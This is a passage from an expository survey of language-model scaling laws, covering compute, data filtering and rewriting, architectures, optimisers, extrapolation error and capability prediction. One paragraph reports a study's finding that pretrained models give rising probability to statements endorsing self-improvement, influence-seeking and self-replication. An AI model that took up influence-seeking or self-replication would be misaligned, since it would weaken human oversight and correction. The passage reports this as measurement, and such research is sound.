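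Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, put compute back on the axis and asked whether the gaps between test texts close as it grows. They trained 255 transformers, 85 on each of three corpora: openly licensed text, filtered web pages, and web pages mixed with synthetic rewrites. Budgets ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. For each pair of tests, they divided one loss by the other and fitted a power law to the ratio:

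L₁/L₀ = constant × C^Δ

A negative Δ means that the gap is narrowing.

On MMLU, the gaps between subjects mostly closed. For models trained on the openly licensed corpus, humanities questions started 29% behind science and engineering and ended within 5%. For models trained on filtered web pages, the gap shrank from 21% to 12%. The initial gaps varied in size across the three corpora, but they narrowed on all of them.

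More compute reduced loss on all the varieties of English, but at different rates. For every tenfold increase in compute, written Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5% relative to American English, Singaporean English stayed about level, and Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell a further 0.3 to 0.9% behind. Across ten varieties, the trend correlated strongly (above 0.8) with the number of English speakers online when linguists collected the test texts. Held and colleagues take this as a sign that representation in the training data affects the rate of improvement. The gaps shifted in much the same way when they enlarged only the model, but barely moved when they added only data to a small model of fixed size.

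The third set of tests measured how much probability models assign to statements that express risky attitudes. The probability of statements endorsing self-improvement, influence-seeking and self-replication rose with compute on all three corpora. The probability of statements endorsing scheming or resisting correction stayed flat or fell. The models were only pretrained, and the tests did not measure their behaviour.

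Δ does not isolate the exponents, because the ratio uses total losses, including their irreducible floors. Suppose two texts have floors of 1 and 2 nats, and the reducible loss on each falls from 1 nat to 0.5. The ratio of the total losses then rises from 1.5 to 1.67, which looks like a widening gap. If the texts instead had the same floor and exponent but different coefficients, the ratio would shrink toward 1, which looks like convergence. The results for English dialects and exam subjects may therefore reflect differences in floors and coefficients as much as differences in the rate of learning. This matters for any theory of the exponents, but hardly at all for deciding where a model will lag.

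### Choosing examples as the dataset grows

Hestness and colleagues had suggested selecting data to make error fall faster than a power law. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) reported that adaptive pruning, which discards the less useful examples, can do this and bring the decline close to exponential.

Hutter's model of memorised items helps explain why selecting examples might change an exponent when ordinary filtering would not. If item frequencies follow Zipf's law and D examples are sampled at random, the error falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). If the D examples instead covered the D most common items once each, the learner would know all of those items and the error would fall as D^(−a). For a = 0.5, the exponent rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so halving the error takes four times as many training examples instead of eight times as many.

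Collecting the top D examples takes a random pool of about D^(1+a) examples, so when a = 0.5, selecting four times as many requires a pool eight times as large. In this model, selection saves compute but does not reduce the amount of raw data needed. The selection must also become stricter as the pool grows. A filter that always keeps the same fraction of the useful examples has the same effect as multiplying D by a constant, so it can change only the coefficient.

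The filters in QualityPajama, like those behind C4 and FineWeb, are fixed and applied once before training. Ardalani and colleagues found that power laws described the losses on this filtered data well. A flexible statistical model of what the formula missed added less than 1% to the uncertainty of its predictions. Language-model training at this scale therefore shows no exponential decline, but adaptive selection, which might produce one, hasn't been tested. Selection can also fail to help. Pages with higher PageRank scores gave better results than pages with lower ones, but keeping only the high-scoring pages was no better than keeping everything. Pages missing from the ranking gave the best results, possibly because they were newer.

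### Rewriting the text

A developer can also change the structure of a corpus by having a language model rewrite it. Ardalani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to turn web pages into encyclopedia-style articles, textbook chapters, or lists of questions and answers, then mixed the results with natural text. These are the fits for questions and answers, with the last column again calculated from the exponents:

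| Training text | α_N | α_D | Floor E | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural web text | 0.38 | 0.32 | 1.42 | 54 times |
| One third rewritten | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1.41 | 41 times |
| Two thirds rewritten | 0.48 | 0.34 | 1.53 | 33 times |
| All rewritten | 0.47 | 0.29 | 1.43 | 47 times |

The floors here are plausible and close together, so the exponents are more trustworthy than those from the filtering experiments. Both mixtures have higher compute exponents than either pure dataset. At 10^21 FLOP, the constants predict a loss of about 2.9 nats for the two-thirds mixture and 3.7 for natural text, which would need more than ten times the compute to match the mixture's loss. At very large budgets, the one-third mixture should reach a lower loss than the two-thirds mixture because its floor is lower. The budget at which this happens is uncertain because it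 depends on a difference of 0.12 nats between two fitted floors. The researchers found more generally that the best proportion of rewritten text changes with scale.

The rewritten datasets were also ranked more consistently across test texts than the filtered ones. When datasets were ranked by α_D, the average rank correlation between test texts was 0.91 among rewritten datasets and 0.32 among filtered ones. This may be because rewriting changes the text much more than filtering does, so its effect is easier to distinguish from errors in the fits.

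Rewriting a corpus, however, changes its content as well as its form, which makes the gain in the fitted law harder to interpret as evidence about data structure. The Mistral model had learned from a large corpus of its own, and some of that knowledge may enter the new text, especially the textbook chapters, which it wrote from an outline. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train Mistral and to generate the text. The gain may still be real for a developer who already has a suitable model.

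## Training different architectures on the same data

If the data alone set the exponent, training a different network on the same corpus should raise or lower the loss curve without changing its steepness. Early comparisons on real text mostly showed this. Hestness and colleagues got almost the same data exponent from two recurrent architectures, the LSTM and the recurrent highway network, trained on the same corpus. An LSTM reads tokens in order and carries a fixed-size memory from each one to the next, without attention layers.

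Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's proportions, such as its width relative to its depth, could vary widely with little effect on its loss. Their LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to published models and let the exponents improve steadily over time. The estimated improvement was so small that they left it out of their main analysis. This is evidence against a steady drift in the exponents, but a single change of architecture could still have shifted them.

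### Ten architectures on one corpus

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared the standard transformer with about ten alternatives. They trained every model on C4 for about 524,000 updates. The table gives the loss for five of the architectures at up to five sizes. The gated transformer adds multiplicative gates to some layers, and the Evolved Transformer came from an automated search. Lightweight convolutions replace attention with filters over neighbouring tokens, and the Performer approximates attention using less compute.

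| Architecture | About 20 million parameters | About 70 million | About 220 million | 0.7–1.0 billion | 2.2–2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Gated transformer | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | not trained |

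The ranking of the architectures changes with size. The Evolved Transformer is slightly ahead of the standard transformer at the smallest size and behind it at the largest. Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to each architecture's results and compared the slopes. The standard transformer had the steepest slope against compute. Its loss fell by about 0.54 nats for every tenfold increase in compute. They concluded that architectures scale differently, and that designs similar to the standard transformer tend to scale like it.

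These slopes differ from scaling exponents because they also depend on the coefficient. An architecture with a lower coefficient has less reducible loss, so its loss falls by fewer nats even if its exponent is the same. The gated transformer's lead of 0.12 nats, which disappears at the largest size, could come from a difference in coefficient alone. All the models also trained on the same amount of text, so the data penalty limited the largest ones regardless of architecture.

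The results for lightweight convolutions are harder to explain this way. If two curves share a floor and an exponent, the gap between them has to shrink as the models grow, but here it widened from 0.03 to 0.26 nats. So the curves must differ in exponent or floor. A higher floor is plausible, because a network that sees only nearby tokens can't use information from much earlier in the text, however large it is.

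All the models also used the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule, which closely followed an earlier recipe for transformers. Some of the other architectures might have scaled better with settings tuned for them.

### LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that architecture can change the exponent on real text, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million on C4, using the same tokenizer and 40 training tokens per parameter. To set the learning rate for the full runs, they tried eight rates at each of 11 model sizes in short runs for each architecture.

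They also trained an older-style transformer without four later improvements to the activation function, normalisation, position markers and learning-rate schedule. For each design, they took the lowest loss at each amount of compute above 10^16 FLOP, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

| Architecture | α_C | Coefficient K | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
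|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 1,700 times |
| Older-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 2,400 times |
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 | 31,000 times |

The four improvements barely change the exponent, but replacing the LSTM with a transformer raises it by nearly 40%. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats and 26 times as much to reach 4.4.

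The fitted curves also give the compute multiplier at any budget. If the transformer uses C FLOP, the LSTM needs more compute by a factor of

constant × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = constant × C^0.39

With the constants in the table, this factor is about 15 at 10^16 FLOP and 8,000 at 10^23. It also depends on which model's budget is fixed. An LSTM trained with 10^23 FLOP would match a transformer trained with about 650 times less compute, not 8,000 times less, because the two are then compared at a higher loss, where the curves are closer together.

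Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 6,930 times over the same period. Their total rose to 21,400 times when they extrapolated to the largest budgets of 2025, which they put at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers contributed a factor of 846 to that total, and moving from Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Chinchilla's contributed nearly 10. These two scale-dependent changes make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale, so algorithms have improved far less for small models.

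The extrapolation is very uncertain. The largest transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so 10^23 is around 500,000 times larger. A sensitivity analysis had a central estimate of 3,360 for the total gain by 2023. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction gave totals from 485 to 35,860 with the fitted loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million with the coefficients held fixed instead.

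The curve for transformers also looks wrong at large scale. At 10^23 FLOP it predicts a loss of 2.53 nats, whereas the refitted Chinchilla formula gives 2.03 for a compute-optimal model. The comparison is rough because the corpora and tokenizers differ, but a gap of half a nat suggests that the slope measured on tiny models does not hold for larger ones. If the transformer's curve becomes steeper at larger scale, the LSTM's might too, and a multiplier based on the early slopes would be wrong.

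The LSTMs may also not have been set up well. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on scaling them, and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the exponent. Removing dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. In training, errors propagated back through only 32 tokens of the LSTM's input, while the transformer's attention covered all 128 tokens of each sequence. This could have prevented the LSTMs from learning to use longer context. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size and had a lower exponent.

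Other evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol, who also found a higher exponent for transformers than for LSTMs in acoustic models. But they also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found little difference in the data exponent between several architectures, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid.

### A modern recurrent network

A newer recurrent network doesn't show the same disadvantage. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a whole sequence in parallel during training. They did 672 training runs on filtered web pages, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and compute budgets of up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

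At 22 tokens per parameter, loss fell as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.050 for transformers and 0.047 for xLSTM. At higher ratios, the exponents stayed within about 0.002 of each other. The two curves are therefore nearly parallel, and the xLSTM models had the lower loss at every budget tested. These fits have no floor, so their exponents are not comparable with the values of 0.093 and 0.067 above.

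Much of xLSTM's advantage seems to come from needing less compute to train each parameter. The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the context length, whereas the compute needed for xLSTM's memory grows in proportion to it. With contexts of 8,192 tokens, the best xLSTM for a given compute budget has more parameters than the best transformer but trains on a similar number of tokens. When Beck and colleagues plotted the loss of these compute-optimal models against their size, both architectures fell close to the same line, which suggests that xLSTM does not learn more per parameter.

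The size of the advantage therefore depends on the context length, and it grew as the researchers lengthened the context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. They counted operations in detail because the usual estimate of compute, 6ND, leaves out the compute used by attention and would have hidden this effect.

xLSTM's developers carried out this study and based the training recipe for both architectures on one they had written for xLSTM. A recipe developed for transformers might have narrowed the gap. Even so, it is unlikely that recurrence alone caused the low exponent of the older LSTMs. xLSTM is also recurrent, but it alternates its memory layers with the same kind of feedforward layers that transformers use, and its models are far deeper than a single layer.

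Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which several other architectures whose compute grows in proportion to context length also scaled about as well as transformers. The state-space model Mamba, which also summarises earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, nearly matched a similar-sized Llama model in the comparison by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Results at a single size can't show whether the exponents match.

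### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore have many more parameters than a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, without needing more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from published comparisons that this design reduces training compute by at most a factor of about two when the number of experts is fixed. One study reported a factor of three, but it did not compare the models at their best sizes for the same amount of compute.

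It is less clear whether the saving grows with scale. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had one of the shallowest slopes in the experiments by Tay and colleagues, but they warn that they scaled its largest version poorly. That version, with 30 billion parameters, had a higher loss than the next size down. A line fitted to the other four main sizes shows loss falling by about 0.50 nats per tenfold increase in compute, close to the standard transformer's 0.54 and compatible with a constant-factor gain. Gundlach and colleagues add that newer methods, which increase the number of experts as models grow, might produce a gain that depends on scale.

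### Muon and other optimisers

Researchers disagree more about the optimiser. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, is a variant of Adam. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the size of the update across directions.

*Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimiser reached the same loss as AdamW with 48–52% of the compute, and that the saving grew slightly with model size. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a smaller gain, with AdamW needing 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and about 2.0 times as much as a variant called MuonMD. In power-law fits without a floor, all three optimisers had an exponent of about 0.05, so the gain was almost entirely in the coefficient.

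Other experiments suggest that the gain shrinks as models grow. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that Muon's advantage over AdamW fell from about 1.4-fold in small models to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. They also fitted the standard formula to both optimisers, and the last column combines the two exponents.

| Optimiser | α_N | α_D | Floor E | α_C |
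|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.156 | 0.280 | 1.73 | 0.100 |
| Muon | 0.186 | 0.207 | 1.81 | 0.098 |

The individual exponents differ, but the compute exponents are almost equal. The fits predict that Muon will fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, but this is weak evidence that the curves cross. The predicted gap is only about 0.002 nats, which is smaller than the typical error of either fit. It also depends on Muon having a higher fitted loss floor, even though an optimiser can't make the text itself less predictable.

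Ramani and Jain found a much larger effect in simulations for *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). They used a version of the random-feature model from Maloney and colleagues and measured how quickly the loss fell as the number of features grew. When the data's spectrum decayed with a = 1, the exponent α_N was 0.12 for plain gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon. The gap between gradient descent and the Muon stand-in was much smaller when the spectrum was flatter.

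The same mechanism separates single-pass training from the best fit in the spectral theories. A larger model has extra features that gradient descent doesn't learn to use in the time available, but an optimiser that learns all directions at similar speeds can use them. These simulations stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps, and their networks did not learn features. Ramani and Jain did not test language models and say it is an open question whether the change in exponent would appear in them.

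Which optimiser performs better can depend on whether the comparison holds data or training time equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW by training two language models and two image classifiers with each optimiser from the same starting weights. Muon won every main comparison with equal data. With equal training time, Muon won on images but AdamW won on language, because the reference version of Muon spent over half of the training time on its own calculations. Muon was also more sensitive to tuning. With a single randomly chosen configuration, its expected shortfall from the best result was 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

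### Why text shows smaller differences than grammars

On the artificial grammars, convolutional networks had twice the data exponent of transformers, partly because their filters matched the grammars' fixed tree structure. Text has no such fixed structure, and on C4 the lightweight convolutions tested by Tay and colleagues fell further behind transformers as model size increased. The two kinds of convolutional network differ, but the results show that an advantage on a grammar does not necessarily carry over to text.

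The reason modern architectures have such similar exponents on text is less certain. Cagnetta and colleagues would expect similar exponents from architectures that learn quickly enough within their prediction horizon, which the older LSTMs might not do. Liu and Gore would instead point to features the architectures share, such as softmax outputs and limited width. LSTMs have these too, but at losses of 4 to 5 nats their predictions may be too flat for the one-third law to apply. No experiment has yet tested either explanation of the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

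An architecture may also match only part of the structure of text. Suppose a new design doubles the compute exponent from 0.18 to 0.36, but only for patterns that account for 20% of the reducible loss at the scale where the two designs perform equally. After a thousandfold increase in compute from that scale, the old design would need about 2.3 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. That ratio could never exceed 3.5, because the remaining 80% of the loss would still fall at the old rate. Researchers who compared the two designs at large scale would see an almost constant gain and conclude that the exponent had not changed.

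This is conjecture, since nobody has measured how much of the loss on text comes from each kind of pattern. One could test it by training several architectures on a series of datasets ranging from a regular grammar to real text, and checking whether the difference in exponents shrinks gradually or disappears as soon as the phrases vary in length.

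## How far a fitted curve can be extended

Forecasting the loss at a larger compute budget requires assuming that the fitted curve continues past the largest run in the fit. The curve's constants depend partly on choices made during fitting, and several well-known disagreements about scaling laws come from such choices. The curve may also bend at larger scales as text or learnable structure runs out.

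### Choices that change the exponent

The fitted exponent can depend heavily on whether the curve includes a floor. When Barkeshli and colleagues added one to the Pythia fit by Michaud and colleagues, the exponent nearly doubled and the squared error fell almost tenfold.

Leaving out the floor makes the fitted exponent too small, but the fit can still predict too low a loss. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal run with 10^21 FLOP has a loss of 2.30 nats, of which 0.48 is reducible. The reducible part falls with an exponent of 0.178, so the whole loss falls with an apparent exponent of 0.178 × 0.48/2.30, or about 0.037. A straight line with this slope on logarithmic axes predicts a loss of 1.78 nats after a thousandfold increase in compute, whereas the formula predicts 1.96 and has a floor of 1.82.

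Researchers also have to choose which parameters to count. Embedding parameters, which represent the tokens in the vocabulary, make up a large share of a small model. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, they account for about half of the parameters in a model with a width of 512 and eight layers, but less than 1% in one with a width of 8,192 and 80 layers. Leaving them out therefore reduces the count proportionally far more for small models than for large ones, which makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute.

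Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of their count of model size and found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found about C^0.5. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be about 155 times larger under the first rule and 32 times larger under the second. Barkeshli and colleagues came close to both results with a single set of two-layer transformers. When they counted embeddings, model size and data grew at nearly the same rate. When they did not, model size grew as C^0.74 and data as C^0.39. Kaplan's exponent for data was 0.27, so leaving out embeddings explains Kaplan's result for model size better than the result for data. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) mentions other causes that Porian and colleagues identified, including how researchers count operations and tune models of different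 sizes.

The published Chinchilla formula also had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of 245 runs from the colours of the points in a published figure, to within about 0.01 nats. They left out five outliers and refitted the formula:

| Fit | Floor E | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 ± 0.03 | 0.348 ± 0.02 | 0.366 ± 0.02 |

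Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. They had also rounded α_D to 0.28 in the paper, which makes the data penalty about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The original constants implied that a model like Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with Chinchilla's actual training and with the team's other two methods. The two fits' predicted losses differ by 0.05 nats at Chinchilla's size and token count, and by 0.09 nats after a thousandfold increase in compute split evenly between parameters and tokens.

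Even the refitted formula assumes that α_D is the same for every model size, but when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each size separately, they got exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6. Ten times as much data would cut the data penalty to 50% of its starting value with an exponent of 0.3, and to 25% with an exponent of 0.6. The separate fits had about a sixth of the formula's squared error, although they had many more constants to adjust. The fitted values changed noticeably with the range of runs included, and the published confidence intervals do not cover this source of error.

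### A thousandfold increase in compute

Barkeshli and colleagues obtained compute exponents (α_C) ranging from 0.16 for the Chinchilla runs to 0.21 for their own two-layer transformers. A thousandfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss to 33% of its starting value at an exponent of 0.16 and to 23% at 0.21.

As *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs. An error of 0.01 changes the predicted reducible loss by about 7% after a thousandfold increase in compute and by 15% after a millionfold increase.

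Uncertainty about the floor widens the range further. Suppose a developer measures a loss of 2.30 nats and wants to predict the loss with a thousand times the compute:

| Assumed floor | Predicted loss at α_C = 0.16 | Predicted loss at α_C = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.69 (original Chinchilla fit) | 1.89 | 1.83 |
| 1.76 (refit minus two standard errors) | 1.94 | 1.89 |
| 1.82 (refit) | 1.98 | 1.93 |
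| 1.88 (refit plus two standard errors) | 2.02 | 1.98 |

If the floor is known to be 1.82, the two exponents give forecasts 0.05 nats apart. Across the whole table, the forecasts range from 1.83 to 2.02. Even a 0.05-nat difference is substantial, because lowering the loss from 1.98 to 1.93 takes about seven times the compute in the refitted formula.

Some combinations in the table are more plausible than others, because a fit with a lower floor also tends to have a lower exponent. The original Chinchilla fit has a floor of 1.69 and an α_C of about 0.155, while the refit has a floor of 1.82 and an α_C of 0.178. Starting from 2.30 nats, the two fits predict 1.90 and 1.96, a much narrower range than the table's. The gap between their predictions grows with further extrapolation and approaches the difference between their floors, about 0.12 nats.

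### Different curves through the same runs

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much a forecast can vary without making the fit worse. They took four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, and fitted the standard formula in the usual way, searching from 3,125 starting combinations of constants and keeping the best result. They then looked for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, the most and least optimistic of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

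Some of this spread comes from failing to find the best-fitting curve. The usual procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But on artificial data, two curves with errors within 1% of the minimum still implied amounts of compute that differed by a factor of 75.

To find out how good a fit could be, Mlodozeniec and Frei divided the possible values of the constants into boxes, calculated a lower limit on the fitting error within each box, and discarded boxes that could not contain the best fit. This method can also give a guaranteed range of forecasts within minutes for a curve with three constants, but it is still too slow at the required precision for the standard formula, which has five.

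Errors in individual pilot runs also affect the forecast, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calculates by how much when the floor is known. In that case, fitting the reducible loss means fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. Suppose five pilot runs cover a hundredfold range of compute, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the developer extrapolates a thousandfold beyond the largest. A 1% error in the reducible loss of the largest run then shifts the forecast by 1.8%. The same error in the smallest run shifts it by 1.4% in the opposite direction, and in the middle run by only 0.2%. Repeating the largest and smallest runs with different random seeds would therefore improve the forecast more than repeating the middle one.

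Some forecasts have nevertheless been very accurate. Marin, a community that publishes its language models, registered a forecast before using 10^23 FLOP to train a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. According to the page for *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a smaller Marin model in the same series, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and took 300 times less compute than the run. If the refitted Chinchilla constants apply, a 0.2% error in loss at this scale is equivalent to a change of about 11% in compute, and a 1% error to a change of about 66%.

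Marin's models were also one of the four sets for which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely diverging curves. An accurate forecast shows that the chosen curve was good, but other curves that fitted the pilot runs equally well could have given worse forecasts.

Accurate extrapolation is also possible outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models trained on particle-physics data with at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much compute. The law's predictions of their loss were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. These are percentages of the total loss, so the errors could be considerably larger as percentages of the reducible part.

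### Ways the data can bend the curve

Even if a curve fits the pilot runs perfectly, larger runs may depart from it. For example, the spectral theories predict a plateau once a model has learned every direction in the data.

The context window can also limit how far a fitted curve can be extended. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the loss of a model that reads at most W tokens levels off above the true floor, leaving a gap that shrinks as W^(−γ). With the γ of 0.265 measured on WikiText, quadrupling the window would remove about 31% of the gap. A curve fitted only to runs that use less context than the window allows would predict that the loss keeps falling at the old rate.

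A developer may run out of distinct text before reaching either limit. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the best number of training tokens grows with compute C as C^0.49. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, a thousandfold increase in compute would raise the best number to about 40 trillion. A developer with 10 trillion suitable tokens would run out at about 57 times Chinchilla's compute. A filter that kept only a quarter of those tokens would lower that to about three times, so the gain from better text would have to make up for the earlier shortage.

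Developers can then train on the same text more than once. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for this case, which Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, describe and test. It replaces D in the standard formula with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U · (1 + r · (1 − e^(−R/r)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and r is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses value. If r is large, the first few repeats are worth almost as much as new text. The effective amount of text never exceeds (1 + r) times the distinct text, no matter how often it is repeated. The formula applies a similar discount to parameters beyond the number that suits the distinct text.

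The table shows the effect for an illustrative r of 15, with the refitted α_D of 0.367. Each penalty is a percentage of the data penalty after one pass.

| Passes over the text | Effective data | Data penalty with repeated text | Data penalty if all the text were new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 62% | 60% |
| 16 | 10.5 × U | 42% | 36% |
| 64 | 15.8 × U | 36% | 22% |
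| No limit | 16 × U | 36% | 0% |

Four passes over the same text are nearly as good as one pass over four times as much text. Going from 16 passes to 64 quadruples the compute for a fixed model but lowers the penalty only from 42% to 36%. With repetition, the loss approaches a higher floor that depends on the amount of distinct text, and a curve fitted to single-pass runs would not include that floor.

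Caballero and colleagues tested this formula on the runs released by Muennighoff and colleagues. When extrapolated to runs left out of the fit, it had a typical error of about 6%, compared with 0.8% for their own formula. One weakness of the Muennighoff formula is that repetition never raises the predicted loss. In practice, a model can overfit after many passes, memorising details of the training text and getting worse on unseen text.

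A change in the mixture of training data can also bend the curve, and a developer may be unable to avoid one when scaling up. Suppose a fifth of a 100-billion-token pilot run comes from a 200-billion-token collection of textbooks. The pilot run uses only a tenth of the collection, but a 10-trillion-token run would need ten passes over all of it to keep the same proportion. With only one pass, the textbooks' share would fall from 20% to 2%, which changes the distribution that the model learns. Different mixtures can have different floors, coefficients and exponents, so the law fitted to the pilot runs may not hold for the larger run.

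### Formulas that allow for bends

The standard formula adds the penalties for model size and data, so doubling the data lowers the loss by the same number of nats in a small model as in a large one. *Skaling*, by Videau and colleagues at Meta, found instead that larger models gain more from extra data. Their formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a power:

L = E + (A/N^p + B/D^q)^k

When k = 1, this is the standard formula. For any other k, the benefit of more data depends on model size. When data are plentiful, the loss falls with model size at an exponent of p·k, so p itself is not comparable with α_N.

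Videau and colleagues compared this formula with the standard one and with a more complicated one from Farseer. They used the Farseer runs and a set of their own, and tested each formula on runs with larger models and more data than any in the fit. They then repeated the test after fitting only low-compute runs, in which either the model or the dataset was small. The table gives the average error in the predicted loss.

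| Formula | Farseer, full fit | Farseer, cheap runs only | Meta, full fit | Meta, cheap runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.5% | 9.8% | 5.2% | 14.6% |
| Farseer | 2.4% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| *Skaling* | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The standard formula does especially badly when the fitted runs are all unbalanced. At the compute budgets of the largest current models, its estimate of the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs from the *Skaling* formula's by a factor of 100. But the test sets contained only seven and three runs, and Meta's runs were only about ten times larger than the largest run in the fit, so the results do not show which formula would be best for a thousandfold extrapolation.

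Other formulas allow the exponent itself to change. A broken scaling law joins two or more power laws with smooth transitions. For one measure of scale, x, and one break, it can be written as

L − E = K · x^(−p) · (1 + (x/x₀)^(1/f))^(−q·f)

The reducible loss falls with an exponent of p well below x₀ and p + q well above it, which is lower if q is negative. The constant f controls how gradual the transition is. Caballero and colleagues extended this formula to several inputs at once, such as parameters, distinct data and training steps, and added terms for overfitting and for settings such as the learning rate.

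The unified formula extrapolated best on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks. On the Chinchilla runs, its typical error was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the standard formula. Three simplified versions that can approximate the same range of curves usually extrapolated worse, so flexibility alone does not explain the improvement. The full version makes more assumptions about how limits and overfitting affect the loss, and these seem to help it extrapolate correctly.

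Even this formula cannot predict a distant break. Caballero and colleagues tested it on a problem in which a network must find the four relevant bits among 40. The network shows no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, but the formula predicted the later improvement when some of the fitted runs were close enough to the transition. They found that even in a noiseless simulation, extrapolating accurately past a break required fitted points near it.

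A shortage of text is easier to plan for than an unknown limit in the data, because a developer can count the distinct tokens available and imitate the shortage with little compute by training small models for many passes over a small sample. No comparable experiment can show where the spectrum of natural text ends.

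## From predicted loss to predicted capability

Most people who ask what more compute will bring want to know what a model will be able to do. They may not be able to work that out from its predicted loss, even if the prediction is accurate. Marin predicted the final loss of its 25-billion-parameter Delphi model to within 0.2%. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the same model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from smaller models in the Delphi series. A standard scaling law fitted to the smaller models' accuracy underestimated the larger model's score of 25.9% by 13 percentage points.

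### A ladder of small models

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's loss on a task from its parameter count and number of training tokens, then predicted its accuracy from that loss. They fitted both steps using a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on one to ten times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. They then used the fits to predict the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The ladder models had the same architecture and data mix as these two models and took less than 1% of their combined compute to train.

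For the loss step, the researchers measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct answers, in bits per byte, and fitted the standard formula to this task loss. For the accuracy step, they fitted an S-shaped curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder runs. With small rounding differences, the curve is

accuracy = 1 − g / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

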